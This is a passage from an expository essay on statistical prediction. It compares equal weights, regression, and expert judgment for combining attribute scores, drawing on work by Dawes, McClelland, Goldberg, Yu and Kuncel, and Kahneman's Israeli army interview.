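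Ridge regression was the best method overall in Newman's simulations. When attributes overlap, many different weightings fit the past cases about equally well, so ordinary regression can return weights that are far too large or have the wrong sign. Ridge regression adds a small positive number to the diagonal of the table of correlations between the attributes before solving for the weights, which makes them smaller and steadier. If the number is very large, each weight becomes proportional to that attribute's own correlation with the outcome, so attributes with similar correlations get nearly equal weights. A reader commenting on the statistician John Cook's blog post *Robustness of equal weights* makes the same connection, saying that equal weighting is an extreme form of this shrinkage and looks good next to a regression that shrinks too little.

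Investors have a similar problem, because the ideal share of each asset in a portfolio depends on returns and risks that they have to estimate from past data. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) reports a 2009 study in which DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared optimised portfolios with ones that put the same amount into every asset. They estimated that an investor choosing among 50 assets would need five centuries of data before the optimised portfolio reliably did better. Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for working out how to optimise a portfolio, split his own pension contributions equally between stocks and bonds.

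### When equal weights fail

A wrong sign does far more damage than a wrong weight. If three uncorrelated attributes deserve equal weights and one is reversed, the formula above gives a correlation of only .33 between the new sum and the correct one. If the attributes correlate .5 with each other, the correlation between the sums is .58. Wainer advises leaving out any attribute whose direction is in doubt. Some attributes have no single correct direction, because a middling score is best or because the meaning of one score depends on another. These attributes need recoding before they go into the sum.

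Equal weights also do badly when one attribute is much more valid than the rest. Suppose an ability test has a validity of .50 and three other attributes, uncorrelated with it and with each other, have validities of .10 each. The sum of all four has a validity of .40, so the employer would do better to use the test alone. Studies of bankruptcy prediction found a similar result. Loan officers who used five financial ratios to pick out which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt classified 74 per cent correctly. In other studies of the same task, fitted formulas classified about 78 per cent of new cases correctly. Dawes points out in a footnote that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, got 80 per cent.

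Irrelevant attributes also lower validity, because they don't cancel each other out within any one case. The sum of three useful attributes that correlate .5 with each other has a variance of 6. Adding three irrelevant ones raises the variance to 9 and contributes nothing to the prediction, so the validity falls by a factor of √(6/9), for example from .49 to .40. This contradicts a commenter on *The robust beauty of improper linear models*, a forum post about Dawes's paper, who argues that irrelevant attributes cancel out and leave the signal from the relevant ones. Regression would give the irrelevant attributes weights near zero if it had enough cases.

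Dawes ended his 1972 talk by asking how weak an attribute can be before adding it with equal weight makes the prediction worse. Suppose the attributes are uncorrelated. If the first k have validities that add up to V, their sum has a validity of V/√k, and adding another attribute with validity v changes this to (V + v)/√(k + 1). This is an improvement only if v is more than V(√((k + 1)/k) − 1). With three attributes of .30 each, a fourth needs at least .14. In general, a new attribute needs a little under half the average validity of those already in the sum, so an employer can include some fairly weak ones.

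Another commenter on the forum post objects that "it's not 1979" and that anyone can now easily fit a better model. This is true when there is plenty of outcome data. A bank with records of a hundred thousand repaid and defaulted loans has no reason to weight its attributes equally, but an employer who fills one management post a year will never have enough cases to fit a better model, whatever software they use.

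The most serious objection to equal weights concerns negatively correlated attributes. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, accepts the algebra but argues that its main condition, that attributes have no strong negative correlations, seldom holds when someone has to choose one option. An admissions committee doesn't need a formula to prefer a student with a GRE score of 700 and a grade average of 3.8 to one with 400 and 2.5. Once the options that are worse in every respect are removed, each remaining option is better than its rivals on some attribute and worse on another. The attributes therefore correlate negatively among the remaining options, even if they correlate positively in the whole pool.

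In McClelland's simulations with two attributes, the correlation between them among the remaining options is between about −.7 and −1. At −.93, equal weights account for only 12 per cent of the variance in the evaluations of someone whose true weights are .75 and .25. Because the aim is to pick one good option, not to rank them all, he also calculates the chosen option's value as a percentage of the best option's. In one example the options lie along a quarter circle, so a moderate loss on one attribute brings a moderate gain on the other. With the same true weights, the option chosen using equal weights is worth 90 per cent as much as the best one. If the weights are reversed, the chosen option is worth only 60 per cent as much.

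McClelland also describes a case in which the Automobile Club of Southern California had set weights for 11 attributes of cars. Of the 24 cars compared, the one that came top under equal weights scored 59 points on the club's scale, while the best scored 68. The top car was the same as under the club's weights when the attributes were ranked by importance and given weights of 11 for the most important, 10 for the next and so on down to 1. McClelland recommends such rank weights for most choices, since people can usually say which attribute matters more even if they can't say by how much.

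His argument applies to the employer with one post to fill. Candidate 1 is ahead on ability and conscientiousness and candidate 2 on biodata and the interview, so each wins under some set of weights. But the employer can check which weights would favour candidate 2. If ability and biodata count the same, candidate 2 wins only when the interview counts more than three times as much as conscientiousness. Few employers would defend such weights, so the plain sum is a safe guide for this pair.

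### A bullet for the Denver police

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets because they thought the bullets too often failed to stop a person from shooting back. Their chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that it caused far worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. In Dawes's account, the debate confused the policy question of what a bullet should do with the factual question of what each bullet does.

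Hammond and Adelman, who described the case in 1976, separated the two. When they asked which attributes mattered, the policymakers named three: the chance that a person hit in the torso could not return fire, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then scored the bullets on each attribute without deciding which bullet was best. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The bullet with the best total score had more stopping effectiveness than the old one and less risk of injury. The City Council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

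The new bullet was better than the old one on every attribute, so that comparison did not depend on the weights. The weights mattered only for choosing among the remaining contenders. Dawes counts eight bullets that no other bullet beat outright. McClelland reanalysed the scores of all 80 bullets on two attributes, stopping effectiveness and low risk of death, and found that only three could come first in a weighted sum, whatever the weights. If stopping effectiveness gets less than .33 of the total weight, the bullet with the least stopping effectiveness wins. Between .33 and .54 a compromise bullet wins, and above .54 the bullet with the most stopping effectiveness wins. Equal weights, at .5, are close to the upper boundary. For a policymaker whose true weight on stopping effectiveness was .7, the compromise bullet had only 65 per cent of the value of the best one.

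The policymakers' list of attributes caused a further difficulty. According to Dawes, the experts' scores for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost interchangeable. Equal weights on the three attributes therefore give one third of the total to stopping effectiveness and two thirds to what is practically a single attribute. By McClelland's figures, one third is the weight at which the choice switches from the compromise bullet to the one with the least stopping effectiveness. Similarly, an employer who adds up scores from two reasoning tests and an interview has, without deciding to, counted reasoning about twice as heavily as the interview.

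## Why do people lose accuracy when they combine scores themselves?

Weights inferred from an expert's judgments predict about as well as random weights, but a formula that uses either set usually predicts better than the expert. Poor weights can therefore explain only part of the accuracy that experts lose. Researchers separate the causes with the *lens model*, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to describe how people judge things they can't observe directly. Ledyard Tucker gave the model its current mathematical form in 1964.

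### The lens model

Suppose a manager has four attribute scores for each of many candidates, gives every candidate an overall verdict, and later learns how well they all did the job. One regression uses the scores to predict job performance. A second regression uses the same scores to predict the manager's verdicts. The manager's validity, rₐ, is then

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₑ is the validity of the best weighted sum of the scores. It depends on the attributes and the job, not on the manager.
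- G is the correlation between the best weighted sum and the weighted sum that comes closest to the manager's verdicts. It measures how good the manager's weights are.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the manager's verdicts and that second weighted sum. It measures the manager's consistency.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the manager knows something useful that a weighted sum of the scores leaves out.

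The equation follows from how regression works. Each regression splits its target into a weighted sum of the scores and a remainder that correlates with none of the scores. Neither remainder can therefore correlate with either weighted sum, so verdicts and performance can correlate only through the two weighted sums or the two remainders. If we standardise verdicts and performance, the weighted sums have standard deviations of Rₛ and Rₑ, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − Rₛ²) and √(1 − Rₑ²). Multiplying the correlation between the weighted sums by their standard deviations gives one term, and doing the same for the remainders gives the other.

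Suppose Rₑ is .50, G is .80, Rₛ is .70 and C is zero. The best formula then has a validity of .50. The manager's imperfect weights reduce this to .80 × .50 = .40, and the manager's inconsistency reduces it again to .40 × .70 = .28. A model of the judge applies the manager's own weights identically to every candidate, so its validity is .40. By Dunlap's formula, the manager orders 59 of every 100 pairs of candidates correctly, compared with 63 for the model.

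The manager can match the rule's accuracy only through C. The two square roots multiply to .62, so C would have to be .12/.62, or about .19. The better the attribute scores predict the outcome, the higher C must be, because the scores leave less of the outcome for the manager to predict in other ways. If Rₑ were .80, the manager would need a C of about .45.

A careful manager can also have a low Rₛ. For example, a manager who always rejects candidates with a very low score on any attribute will depart from a weighted sum. If this policy is good, the departures help to predict performance and C is positive. If C is zero, the departures don't help, whether they come from a deliberate policy or from inconsistency.

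### Judges against their own models

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, calculated these quantities for the 29 clinical psychologists who had judged the 861 psychiatric patients, and compared each psychologist with a model of that psychologist. The model did better in 25 cases. None of the other four psychologists beat their models by more than about .01.

Goldberg also tested the models on new cases. He fitted them to a tenth of the profiles, about 86, and compared models and clinicians on the rest. The models were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons. In the hospital sample where the clinicians were most accurate, he fitted the models to as few as 33 profiles, each with 11 scores, and the models were more accurate in 62 per cent of the comparisons.

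The gains were small, from .28 to .31 on average, and the lens model equation shows why. Inconsistency lowered the typical clinician's validity by about .07, but some valid knowledge that the model lacked raised it by about .05. The typical clinician's weights were also worse than equal weights, with a G of .68 compared with about .74 (the .34 validity of equal weights in these data divided by the .46 validity of optimal weights).

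Goldberg found that averaging the clinicians' ratings worked better than modelling them. The mean of all 29 ratings had a validity of .35, while a model of that mean had a validity of only .33. Random errors largely cancel out in an average, while the clinicians' shared knowledge remains, so both Rₛ and C went up. However, averaging requires 29 people to read every profile.

Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), is the largest collection of lens model results. It covers 259 tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ slightly from those below.

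| | Typical clinician (Goldberg) | Mean of 29 clinicians (Goldberg) | All tasks (Karelaia and Hogarth) | Tasks with experts (Karelaia and Hogarth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of best weights, Rₑ | .46 | .46 | .79 | .74 |
| Quality of judge's weights, G | .68 | .72 | .81 | .68 |
| Consistency, Rₛ | .77 | .89 | .80 | .83 |
| Knowledge outside the model, C | .08 | .13 | .05 | .17 |
| Validity of judge, rₐ | .28 | .35 | .55 | .49 |
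| Validity of model of the judge, G·Rₑ | .31 | .33 | .64 | .51 |
| C needed to match the model | .13 | .09 | .35 | .23 |

The last row can be calculated from the others using the equation. Across all tasks, people would have needed a C of about .35 to match their own models, but the average C was .05 and the median was zero.

That average is probably too low for real decisions. About four fifths of the tasks were laboratory experiments, in which the experimenter often generated the outcome from the attributes, so no other information could help predict it. Karelaia and Hogarth also entered zero when a paper did not report C. C averaged .13 in tasks where people had to find or rate the attributes themselves and .17 in the 27 tasks with experts. The experts' models therefore beat the experts by only .01 or .02, compared with .11 for novices.

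In the experts' results, poor weights appear to reduce accuracy more than inconsistency does. The experts' weights lower it from .74 to .51, and inconsistency lowers it by only about another .09. The loss from weights is somewhat overstated, because Rₑ comes from weights fitted to the same cases and is therefore too high. Even so, experts who combine scores in their heads seem to lose accuracy in both ways. A plain sum eliminates inconsistency and usually keeps the loss from weights small.

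People also find good weights harder to approximate as the number of attributes grows. G averaged .88 in tasks with two or three attributes and .71 in tasks with more, a group that would include an employer combining four scores.

In tasks that let people learn, which averaged about 100 trials, both G and Rₛ improved. But after allowing for other differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that it helped to tell people the right answer after each judgment or show them the weights they had been using. Telling people how the attributes actually related to the outcome did help, but an employer who knows that could put the weights straight into a formula.

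Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which people received feedback, because most professionals get little. ("Bootstrapping" means replacing judges with models of themselves.) In the 39 tasks they list from medicine, business, education and psychology, the model did better in 28, the judge did better in 10, and one was a tie. Most of the model's gains were below .10. The judges' largest advantages over their models, .14 to .19, came in a study where psychologists and students estimated people's IQ from their responses to inkblots. Unlike Karelaia and Hogarth, Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear sign that the gain depends on expertise. Correcting for measurement error and similar flaws increased the models' advantage.

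In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 1,440 Americans to estimate the average high temperature in each month for one city in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. The participants were not told how accurate they were. Models fitted to such estimates were more accurate than the estimates themselves, and the gain was largest for the southern cities, where the seasons are reversed and the participants knew least.

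### Random weights against assessors

None of these results shows how much accuracy an employer loses through inconsistency. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) examined this using records of 847 candidates for management posts, whom an international consulting firm had assessed for two companies. Psychologists with doctorates put the candidates through interviews, group discussions, a personality test, a cognitive ability test and an "in-basket" exercise, in which the candidate works through a manager's incoming papers. They scored each candidate on seven attributes: adjustment, administration, communication, interpersonal skill, judgment, leadership and motivation. They then combined the seven scores in their heads into an overall rating of how well the candidate fitted the job. The outcome to be predicted was the supervisor's later rating of job performance.

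Yu and Kuncel compared the assessors' overall ratings with several ways of combining the same seven scores. In one simulation, they drew seven random weights between 0 and .5, applied them to every candidate, calculated the validity, and repeated this 10,000 times. This extends the random formulas that Dawes reported. In a second simulation, also repeated 10,000 times, they drew new weights for each candidate to imitate a completely inconsistent assessor.

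| | Financial services company, 1994–1997 | Food retailer, 1980–1988 | Food retailer, 1989–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 231 | 195 | 421 |
| Assessors | 26 | 23 | 30 |
| Validity of assessors' overall ratings | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| Validity of simple sum | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Same random weights for everyone, average | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| New random weights for each candidate, average | .09 | .16 | .12 |
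| Optimal weights, same candidates | .25 | .40 | .30 |
| Share of consistent random weightings that beat the assessors | 77% | 100% | 100% |

At the food retailer, all 10,000 random weightings of the psychologists' own scores predicted performance better than the psychologists did. In the earlier sample, the simple sum put about 61 of every 100 pairs in the right order, and the psychologists about 55. At the financial services company, the methods performed about equally well. With 231 candidates, a correlation near .17 has a margin of error of about .13 either way, so a difference of .01 or .02 could easily be due to chance.

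The assessors may also have seen test profiles, exercise results and résumés, which the formulas did not use, so a lack of information can't explain the assessors' results. Yu and Kuncel fitted the optimal weights to the same candidates. With corrections like those in Kuncel's earlier meta-analysis, these weights would reach only about .14, .33 and .25 on new candidates, no better overall than the simple sum.

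Some of the simulation results don't fit together. By Dawes's proof, random weightings should not beat a plain sum on average, and Yu and Kuncel found that they beat it in only 33 to 39 per cent of runs. Yet at the food retailer, the random weightings' average validity is slightly higher than the sum's. Yu and Kuncel filled gaps in the data by making five versions of each data set, and they may have pooled the five differently for the averages and the percentages. The discrepancy is far smaller than the gap between the formulas and the food retailer's assessors, but it is a reason not to conclude that random weights beat a plain sum.

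Drawing new weights for each candidate roughly halves the validity. Yu and Kuncel take this as a sign of how much damage inconsistency does, but most of the loss occurs because some candidates get larger weights overall, not because priorities change. Suppose one candidate scores 4 on all seven attributes and gets weights that average .2, while another scores 3 on everything and gets weights that average .3. The totals are 5.6 and 6.3, so the worse candidate wins because of the larger weights. This could hardly happen if the scores had first been standardised to average zero. Weights redrawn for each candidate would then have kept at least 87 per cent of the sum's validity, provided that the attributes don't correlate negatively.

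The simulation is therefore closer to an assessor whose standards rise and fall from one candidate to the next than to one who gives more weight to leadership one day and tact the next. The flat maximum largely protects against changing weights, since most sets of positive weights rank people similarly, but it doesn't protect against shifting standards.

People also make mistakes when they know how much weight each score should get. In *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, Mezzadri and Woodford (2026) showed 112 participants at Columbia University seven pairs of numbers, one pair at a time, and asked which side had the higher average. Each number counted equally, and better answers earned more money. Participants did better when the two numbers in each pair were close together than when the same numbers were paired differently. The totals were the same in both cases, so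 participants can't simply have added up each side and compared the results. They seem to have compared the sides pair by pair and lost accuracy when large differences in opposite directions had to cancel out. An employer faces this problem when one candidate is far ahead on conscientiousness and the other is ahead on everything else. However, each pair appeared for less than a second, while an employer has time to add up the scores on paper.

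### Do assessors adapt their weights to the employer?

Assessors accused of inconsistency can reasonably reply that a bank and a supermarket may need different kinds of manager, so an expert ought to weight leadership or administration differently for each. In a detailed 2011 defence of expert assessment, Rob Silzer and Richard Jeanneret argued that assessors can judge how relevant a behaviour is to later performance and can interpret scores in ways that a formula can't in practice.

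In their follow-up, *Testing the value of expert insight* (2022), Yu and Kuncel used assessments from several organisations to test whether assessors adapt their weights well. If they do, the weights in their verdicts at each organisation should resemble the ones that best predict performance there. The weights did not resemble each other at any organisation, and the study found no evidence that the average assessor adapted usefully. In every organisation, a simple sum, a regression and a model of the assessors' own verdicts all predicted performance better than the assessors did.

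The mismatch in weights would not be serious on its own, because of the flat maximum. The simple sum also beat the assessors, which is stronger evidence because a sum makes no allowance for the organisation. The result concerns the average assessor, so a few individuals may still have the skill.

### Which noise does a rule remove?

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three kinds in their 2021 book. *Level noise* is variation in how high judges' ratings are on average, as when one assessor is more generous to everybody than a colleague is. *Pattern noise* is variation in how judges respond to particular cases. Two assessors with the same average may rank the same candidates differently because one cares more about leadership and the other about tact. *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, who would rate the same candidate differently on another day. Goldberg had described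 it in 1970 when he wrote that the clinician "has his days" of boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction. In the book, occasion noise is the passing part of pattern noise, so the total is

noise² = (level noise)² + (stable pattern noise)² + (occasion noise)²

where each term is a standard deviation.

Goldberg's study and Yu and Kuncel's detect different kinds of noise. Adding the same amount to all of one judge's ratings doesn't change their correlation with the outcome, so level noise can't lower a judge's validity when researchers analyze each judge separately. Goldberg calculated a separate validity for each of his 29 clinicians, who each rated all 861 profiles. A low Rₛ in his data means that a clinician departed from their own weights.

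Each assessor at the two companies saw only about 8 to 14 candidates, too few to calculate a validity for each assessor, so Yu and Kuncel pooled all the ratings into one correlation. All three kinds of noise can lower that correlation. Even if 26 assessors had each followed their own weights perfectly, the pooled validity could still have been poor because some were strict and others generous. So the .17, .16 and .13 are not evidence that any single assessor was inconsistent. But pooled validity is what matters to the company, because it has to choose between candidates seen by different assessors.

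Using one rule for everybody removes all three kinds of noise from the combining step. The rule has a single set of weights, which removes pattern noise, and it gives the same total for the same scores no matter who calculates it or when. A separate model of each assessor would remove only occasion noise, because each model would keep its assessor's weights and general severity.

The noise already in the attribute scores remains, and it does more harm when the errors all run in the same direction. If an assessor is half a point too generous on each of the seven attributes, the candidate's sum is 3.5 points too high. Independent errors partly cancel. If each score has its own random error with a standard deviation of half a point, the error in the sum has a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. Addition therefore reduces the effect of careless slips relative to the total, but not the effect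 of an assessor's general severity or of a good first impression that raises every score. If every assessor sees a similar mix of candidates, a company can correct for severity by standardising each assessor's scores before adding them up.

### Dilution by irrelevant information

People also lose accuracy because they can't easily ignore information that doesn't help. Useless facts make them rely less on the useful ones, an effect psychologists call *dilution*. Someone who has just talked to a candidate for an hour, for example, can't leave the conversation out of their judgment. A formula can suffer from dilution too, as when an employer adds irrelevant attributes to a sum, but whoever writes the formula can leave them out.

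Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, tested this with students at Carnegie Mellon University. In the first experiment, 76 students each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. They knew the student's age, subject, year and courses. Before predicting, they received the student's earlier grade average, and the experimenters told them it was the best single predictor. Most then predicted a second student's grade average from the same kind of background facts, without an interview.

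| Basis of prediction | Validity |
|---|---|
| Earlier grades alone | .65 |
| Background facts, including earlier grades | .61 |
| The same facts plus an interview | .31 |

The interviewers would have predicted about twice as well by copying down the earlier grades they had been given. The lens model gives a rough idea of why. Across the three kinds of interview in the experiment, predictions correlated about .58 on average with earlier grades, which had a validity of .65. If everything else in the predictions had been noise, their validity would have been about .58 × .65 = .38. It was .31, so whatever the interviewers added from the conversation seems not to have helped, and may have made their predictions slightly worse.

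In one kind of interview, the interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and in the second half the interviewee secretly answered by a rule, regardless of the truth. The answer was yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. No interview broke down. Interviewers who had received these answers agreed just as strongly as the others that they could infer a lot about the person and had learned something valuable. Their predictions had a validity of .42, compared with .20 after truthful answers to the same type of question and .29 after an ordinary conversation, though these differences could easily be due to chance.

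People can fit almost any answer into a coherent story, a habit Dana and colleagues call *sensemaking*. A free conversation also lets them choose follow-up questions that confirm the story. The researchers mention a job candidate who arrived 25 minutes late and impressed a panel with her composure. She had the wrong time and thought she was five minutes early. The panel never asked why she was late, so they had no reason to doubt their explanation for her composure.

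The loss of accuracy did not appear again in the second experiment, in which 64 students watched a recorded interview instead of conducting one. Their predictions had a validity of .28 with the interview and .26 without it, while earlier grades alone had a validity of .37. The two experiments together still show a significant loss from interviews, but participants predicted only seven semester averages in the first experiment and eight in the second. With so few, one student with an unusually good semester can change the correlations a lot. The evidence that interviews failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced accuracy.

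The students who watched recordings were also poor at recognising random answers. After they made their predictions, the experimenters told them that half of the interviews contained random answers and asked which kind they had seen. Of the 32 who had watched a random interview, 19 thought it was genuine.

In a third experiment, Dana and colleagues described the methods to 169 other students and asked which they would want to use to predict grades as accurately as possible. Most preferred a natural conversation, and 57 per cent preferred an interview with random answers to no interview. 56 per cent ranked predicting without an interview last, although it was the most accurate of these methods in the first experiment.

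## Does an overall impression add anything once the attributes are scored?

The students in Dana and colleagues' experiments wanted to interview people even though interviewing did not improve their predictions, and professional interviewers are at least as attached to their impressions. An organisation can collect both the overall impression and the attribute scores, then combine them using a formula. The Israeli army started doing this in the 1950s, after its interviewers objected to a system that used only the scores.

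### The army interview

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes how he came to design the system. In 1955 he was a 21-year-old lieutenant with a bachelor's degree in psychology, probably the best-trained psychologist in the army. The army already interviewed every man considered for combat duty for 15 to 20 minutes. The interviewers, mostly young women with a few weeks' training, covered a range of topics and formed a general impression of how well the recruit would do. When the army compared these impressions with the recruits' later performance, it found them almost useless. RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* puts the correlation at zero.

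Kahneman saw this kind of failure himself when he helped to assess candidates for officer training by watching them do a group exercise with a telephone pole and a wall. The assessors felt sure they could tell who was a leader, but reports from the officer school showed that their ability to predict performance there was "negligible", as he wrote in his Nobel autobiography (quoted in albertcory50's *my intellectual heroes part 3*).

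He had also just read Meehl's book, and he changed both what the interviewers asked and how they used the answers. The old interviewers had spent their time on what interested them most, the recruit's mental life. The new ones asked factual questions about his life before the army: how many jobs he had held, how punctual he had been, how often he saw his friends and whether he played sports. They used the answers to score six attributes from 1 to 5. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Lovallo, Kahneman and Sibony, 2019) lists these as sense of duty, sociability, energy level, punctuality, capacity for independent thought and "masculine pride".

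The interviewers had to ask about the attributes in a fixed order and score each one before moving to the next. Kahneman wanted to limit the *halo effect*, in which a good first impression raises all the later scores. A formula would then turn the six scores into a rating of fitness for combat, without further input from the interviewers.

The interviewers nearly mutinied, and one complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots. As a compromise, Kahneman asked them to conduct the interview exactly as instructed and then, after the sixth score, to close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and rate him overall from 1 to 5.

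After several hundred interviews, the army collected evaluations from the recruits' commanding officers. The sum of the six scores predicted these evaluations much better than the old impressions had, though still far from perfectly. In Kahneman's words, the interview had gone from "completely useless" to "moderately useful". He had not expected the "close your eyes" rating to do well, but it predicted performance just as well as the sum, so he wrote a formula that weighted the two equally. When he visited the base some 45 years later, the interview had hardly changed and still included the instruction to close one's eyes.

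### A tie between the sum and the impression

Only one of the two comparisons in the army's results tests the combining step. The new sum did better than the old overall impression, but the new interviewers had also asked different questions and scored the answers one attribute at a time, so better information could explain the whole improvement. In the other comparison, the sum and the "close your eyes" rating did equally well. Both came from the same interviewers after the same interviews, so this comparison does test the combining step.

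Kahneman's accounts differ slightly. In a podcast interview with the author Annie Duke (*Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*), he repeated the claim of a tie, calling the final judgment "just as valid as the average of the six ratings". The 2019 article says only that the final rating was "also useful", but adds that the rating and the average together predicted best. It also gives a different date for the work, 1956. Neither the book nor the article gives a correlation, and both appeared more than fifty years after the event, so the army interview is better treated as a well-informed recollection than as a study with numbers that can be checked.

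A tie among a few hundred recruits is also imprecise. Suppose there were 300 recruits, both validities were near .30, and the sum and the rating correlated .80 with each other. Chance alone could then produce a difference of up to about .07 between the validities, or hide a real difference of that size in either direction.

Ganzach and colleagues tested the same question on a large database of structured interview ratings and a relevant outcome. Mechanically combining the interviewers' ratings on separate dimensions predicted the outcome better than their global judgment, and using both was more accurate than using either alone. Kahneman found the two methods equally accurate, but the results are compatible if the true difference is modest. The advantage of using both agrees with the 2019 article.

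Adding a second predictor can also appear to improve prediction merely because a regression fits chance patterns. With 300 cases and a validity of .30 for the first predictor, adding a useless one raises the correlation to about .305 on average. Ganzach and colleagues used a large database, where this effect is negligible, so their result is better evidence on this point than the army's.

The 2019 article also concludes from the army interview that intuition becomes much more accurate if people delay it until they have scored the attributes. This is plausible, since the old impressions were almost useless and the delayed ones were not, but the delayed ones also benefited from the new questions. Kahneman's book doesn't describe a group that asked the new questions and gave an overall rating without scoring the attributes first, which would be needed to isolate the effect of delay. Scoring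 first is not enough to make the final rating good. The psychologists in Yu and Kuncel's study also scored the attributes first, and at the food retailer a plain sum of their scores still predicted much better than their overall ratings.

### How a less valid predictor can add accuracy

In Ganzach and colleagues' data, the overall rating was less accurate than the rule, but adding it to the rule improved the predictions. Averaging a good predictor with a worse one can be more accurate than using either alone, depending on how much the two overlap.

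Call the validity of the sum r₁, the validity of the impression r₂, and the correlation between the sum and the impression r₁₂. After standardising everything, split the impression into two parts. The part that the sum already predicts is r₁₂ times the sum, and it can't add anything. The remainder has a variance of 1 − r₁₂² and a covariance of r₂ − r₁r₁₂ with the outcome. Because the remainder doesn't correlate with the sum, the shares of variance that they explain add up:

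R² = r₁² + (r₂ − r₁r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²)

R is the validity of the best weighted combination of the two. Multiplying out gives the more familiar version:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose the sum of the attribute scores has a validity of .30 and the overall impression has a validity of .28. If the two correlate .80, R² is (.0900 + .0784 − .1344)/.36 = .094, so their combined validity, R, is .31. If they correlate .50, R is .34. The sum alone puts 597 of every 1,000 pairs of recruits in the right order, by Dunlap's formula. Adding the impression raises this to 599 if the correlation is .80 and 609 if it is .50.

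The overall impression helps only if its validity (r₂) is greater than the validity of the attribute scores (r₁) multiplied by the correlation between the scores and the impression (r₁₂). If r₁ is .30 and r₁₂ is .80, r₂ must exceed .24. Below that, the best formula would subtract the impression, so if two recruits had the same attribute scores, the one who impressed the interviewer more would rank lower. An employer would do better to leave the impression out than to use such a formula.

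Kahneman's formula used equal weights, which are less forgiving. For two predictors, Dawes's expression for the validity of an average becomes

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2r₁₂)

The table shows what an impression adds to a sum with a validity of .30 under both methods.

| Correlation between sum and impression | Impression .28, best weights | Impression .28, equal weights | Impression .20, best weights | Impression .20, equal weights |
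|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .41 | .41 | .36 | .35 |
| .50 | .34 | .33 | .31 | .29 |
| .80 | .31 | .31 | .30 (impression left out) | .26 |

If the impression is nearly as valid as the sum, equal weights predict almost as well as the best possible weights, so Kahneman's formula was a sensible choice for the results he describes. If the impression's validity is only .20, equal weights predict worse than the sum alone unless the impression and the sum are only weakly correlated. For equal weights to match the sum alone, the impression needs a validity of .22 if it correlates .50 with the sum, and .27 if it correlates .80.

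The army's tie doesn't establish that the interviewers' intuition contained anything new, because the sum and the rating may not have been exactly equal in validity. If they were, combining them had to improve prediction, because the formula then gives R² = 2r₁²/(1 + r₁₂), which is larger than r₁² unless the two are perfectly correlated. For example, two predictors with validities of .30 that correlate .80 have a combined validity of .32. But the interviewers had just written down six scores, and their final rating may have been only a slightly careless copy of them. If that copy correlated .93 with the sum, its validity would be .28. A few hundred cases are too few to distinguish .28 from .30, yet the rating would add nothing to the sum.

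Yu and Kuncel's results show how the compromise can fail. In the earlier sample from the food retailer, the sum had a validity of .33 and the overall rating .16, so the rating should get a positive weight only if its correlation with the sum was below about .48. A correlation that low is unlikely, because the same psychologists based the rating on the same seven scores. If the correlation were .70, weighting the rating and the sum equally would lower the validity from .33 to .27. At the financial services company, where the sum had a validity of .19 and the assessors' rating .17, the same correlation would give about .20, almost the same as the sum alone.

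### What the impression has to contain

An overall rating that only reweights the scores has little to offer, because most reasonable weightings rank people in nearly the same order. To add much, it has to reflect something that the scores leave out. In the lens model, C measures this. If the formula already uses the best weights and has a validity of Rₑ, adding the judge's verdict gives

R² = Rₑ² + C²(1 − Rₑ²)

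Goldberg's typical clinician had a C of .08, and the best formula had a validity of .46, so adding the clinician's verdict to the formula would raise its validity by less than .01. In Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks with experts, C averaged .17 and the formula's validity averaged .74, and the gain would again be less than .01. If C were still .17 but the formula's validity were only .30, adding the verdict would raise it to .34. An impression can therefore add the most when the attribute scores predict poorly, as they usually do for job performance and probably did for the army's recruits.

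Interviewers are also more likely to produce a useful C than Goldberg's clinicians, who saw only 11 test scores and never met the patients. An army interviewer spent a quarter of an hour with the recruit and may have noticed a quick temper or a sense of humour that no attribute covered. But if overall ratings keep reflecting the same useful observation, the employer can make it an attribute and score it for everyone.

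Later research on the army's system suggests that the interviewers' unscored observations added little. In *An Objective Group Questionnaire as a Substitute for a Personal Interview*, Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar (1982) tried to replace the individual interview with a group questionnaire. The questionnaire predicted performance in elementary training, as judged by commanding officers and fellow soldiers, about as well as the interview did, so they recommended it as the cheaper method. A questionnaire records only answers to its questions, so if meeting the recruits had given interviewers much extra insight, the interview should have predicted better. However, elementary training is an easier test than combat, and using both methods might still predict better than using either alone.

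### One more score or the final verdict

An employer can make an overall rating one more score in a formula, as Kahneman did (Sawyer's mechanical synthesis), or it can look at the attribute scores and base the decision on the overall rating. These procedures are easy to confuse because both involve the same interview, scores and intuitive judgment.

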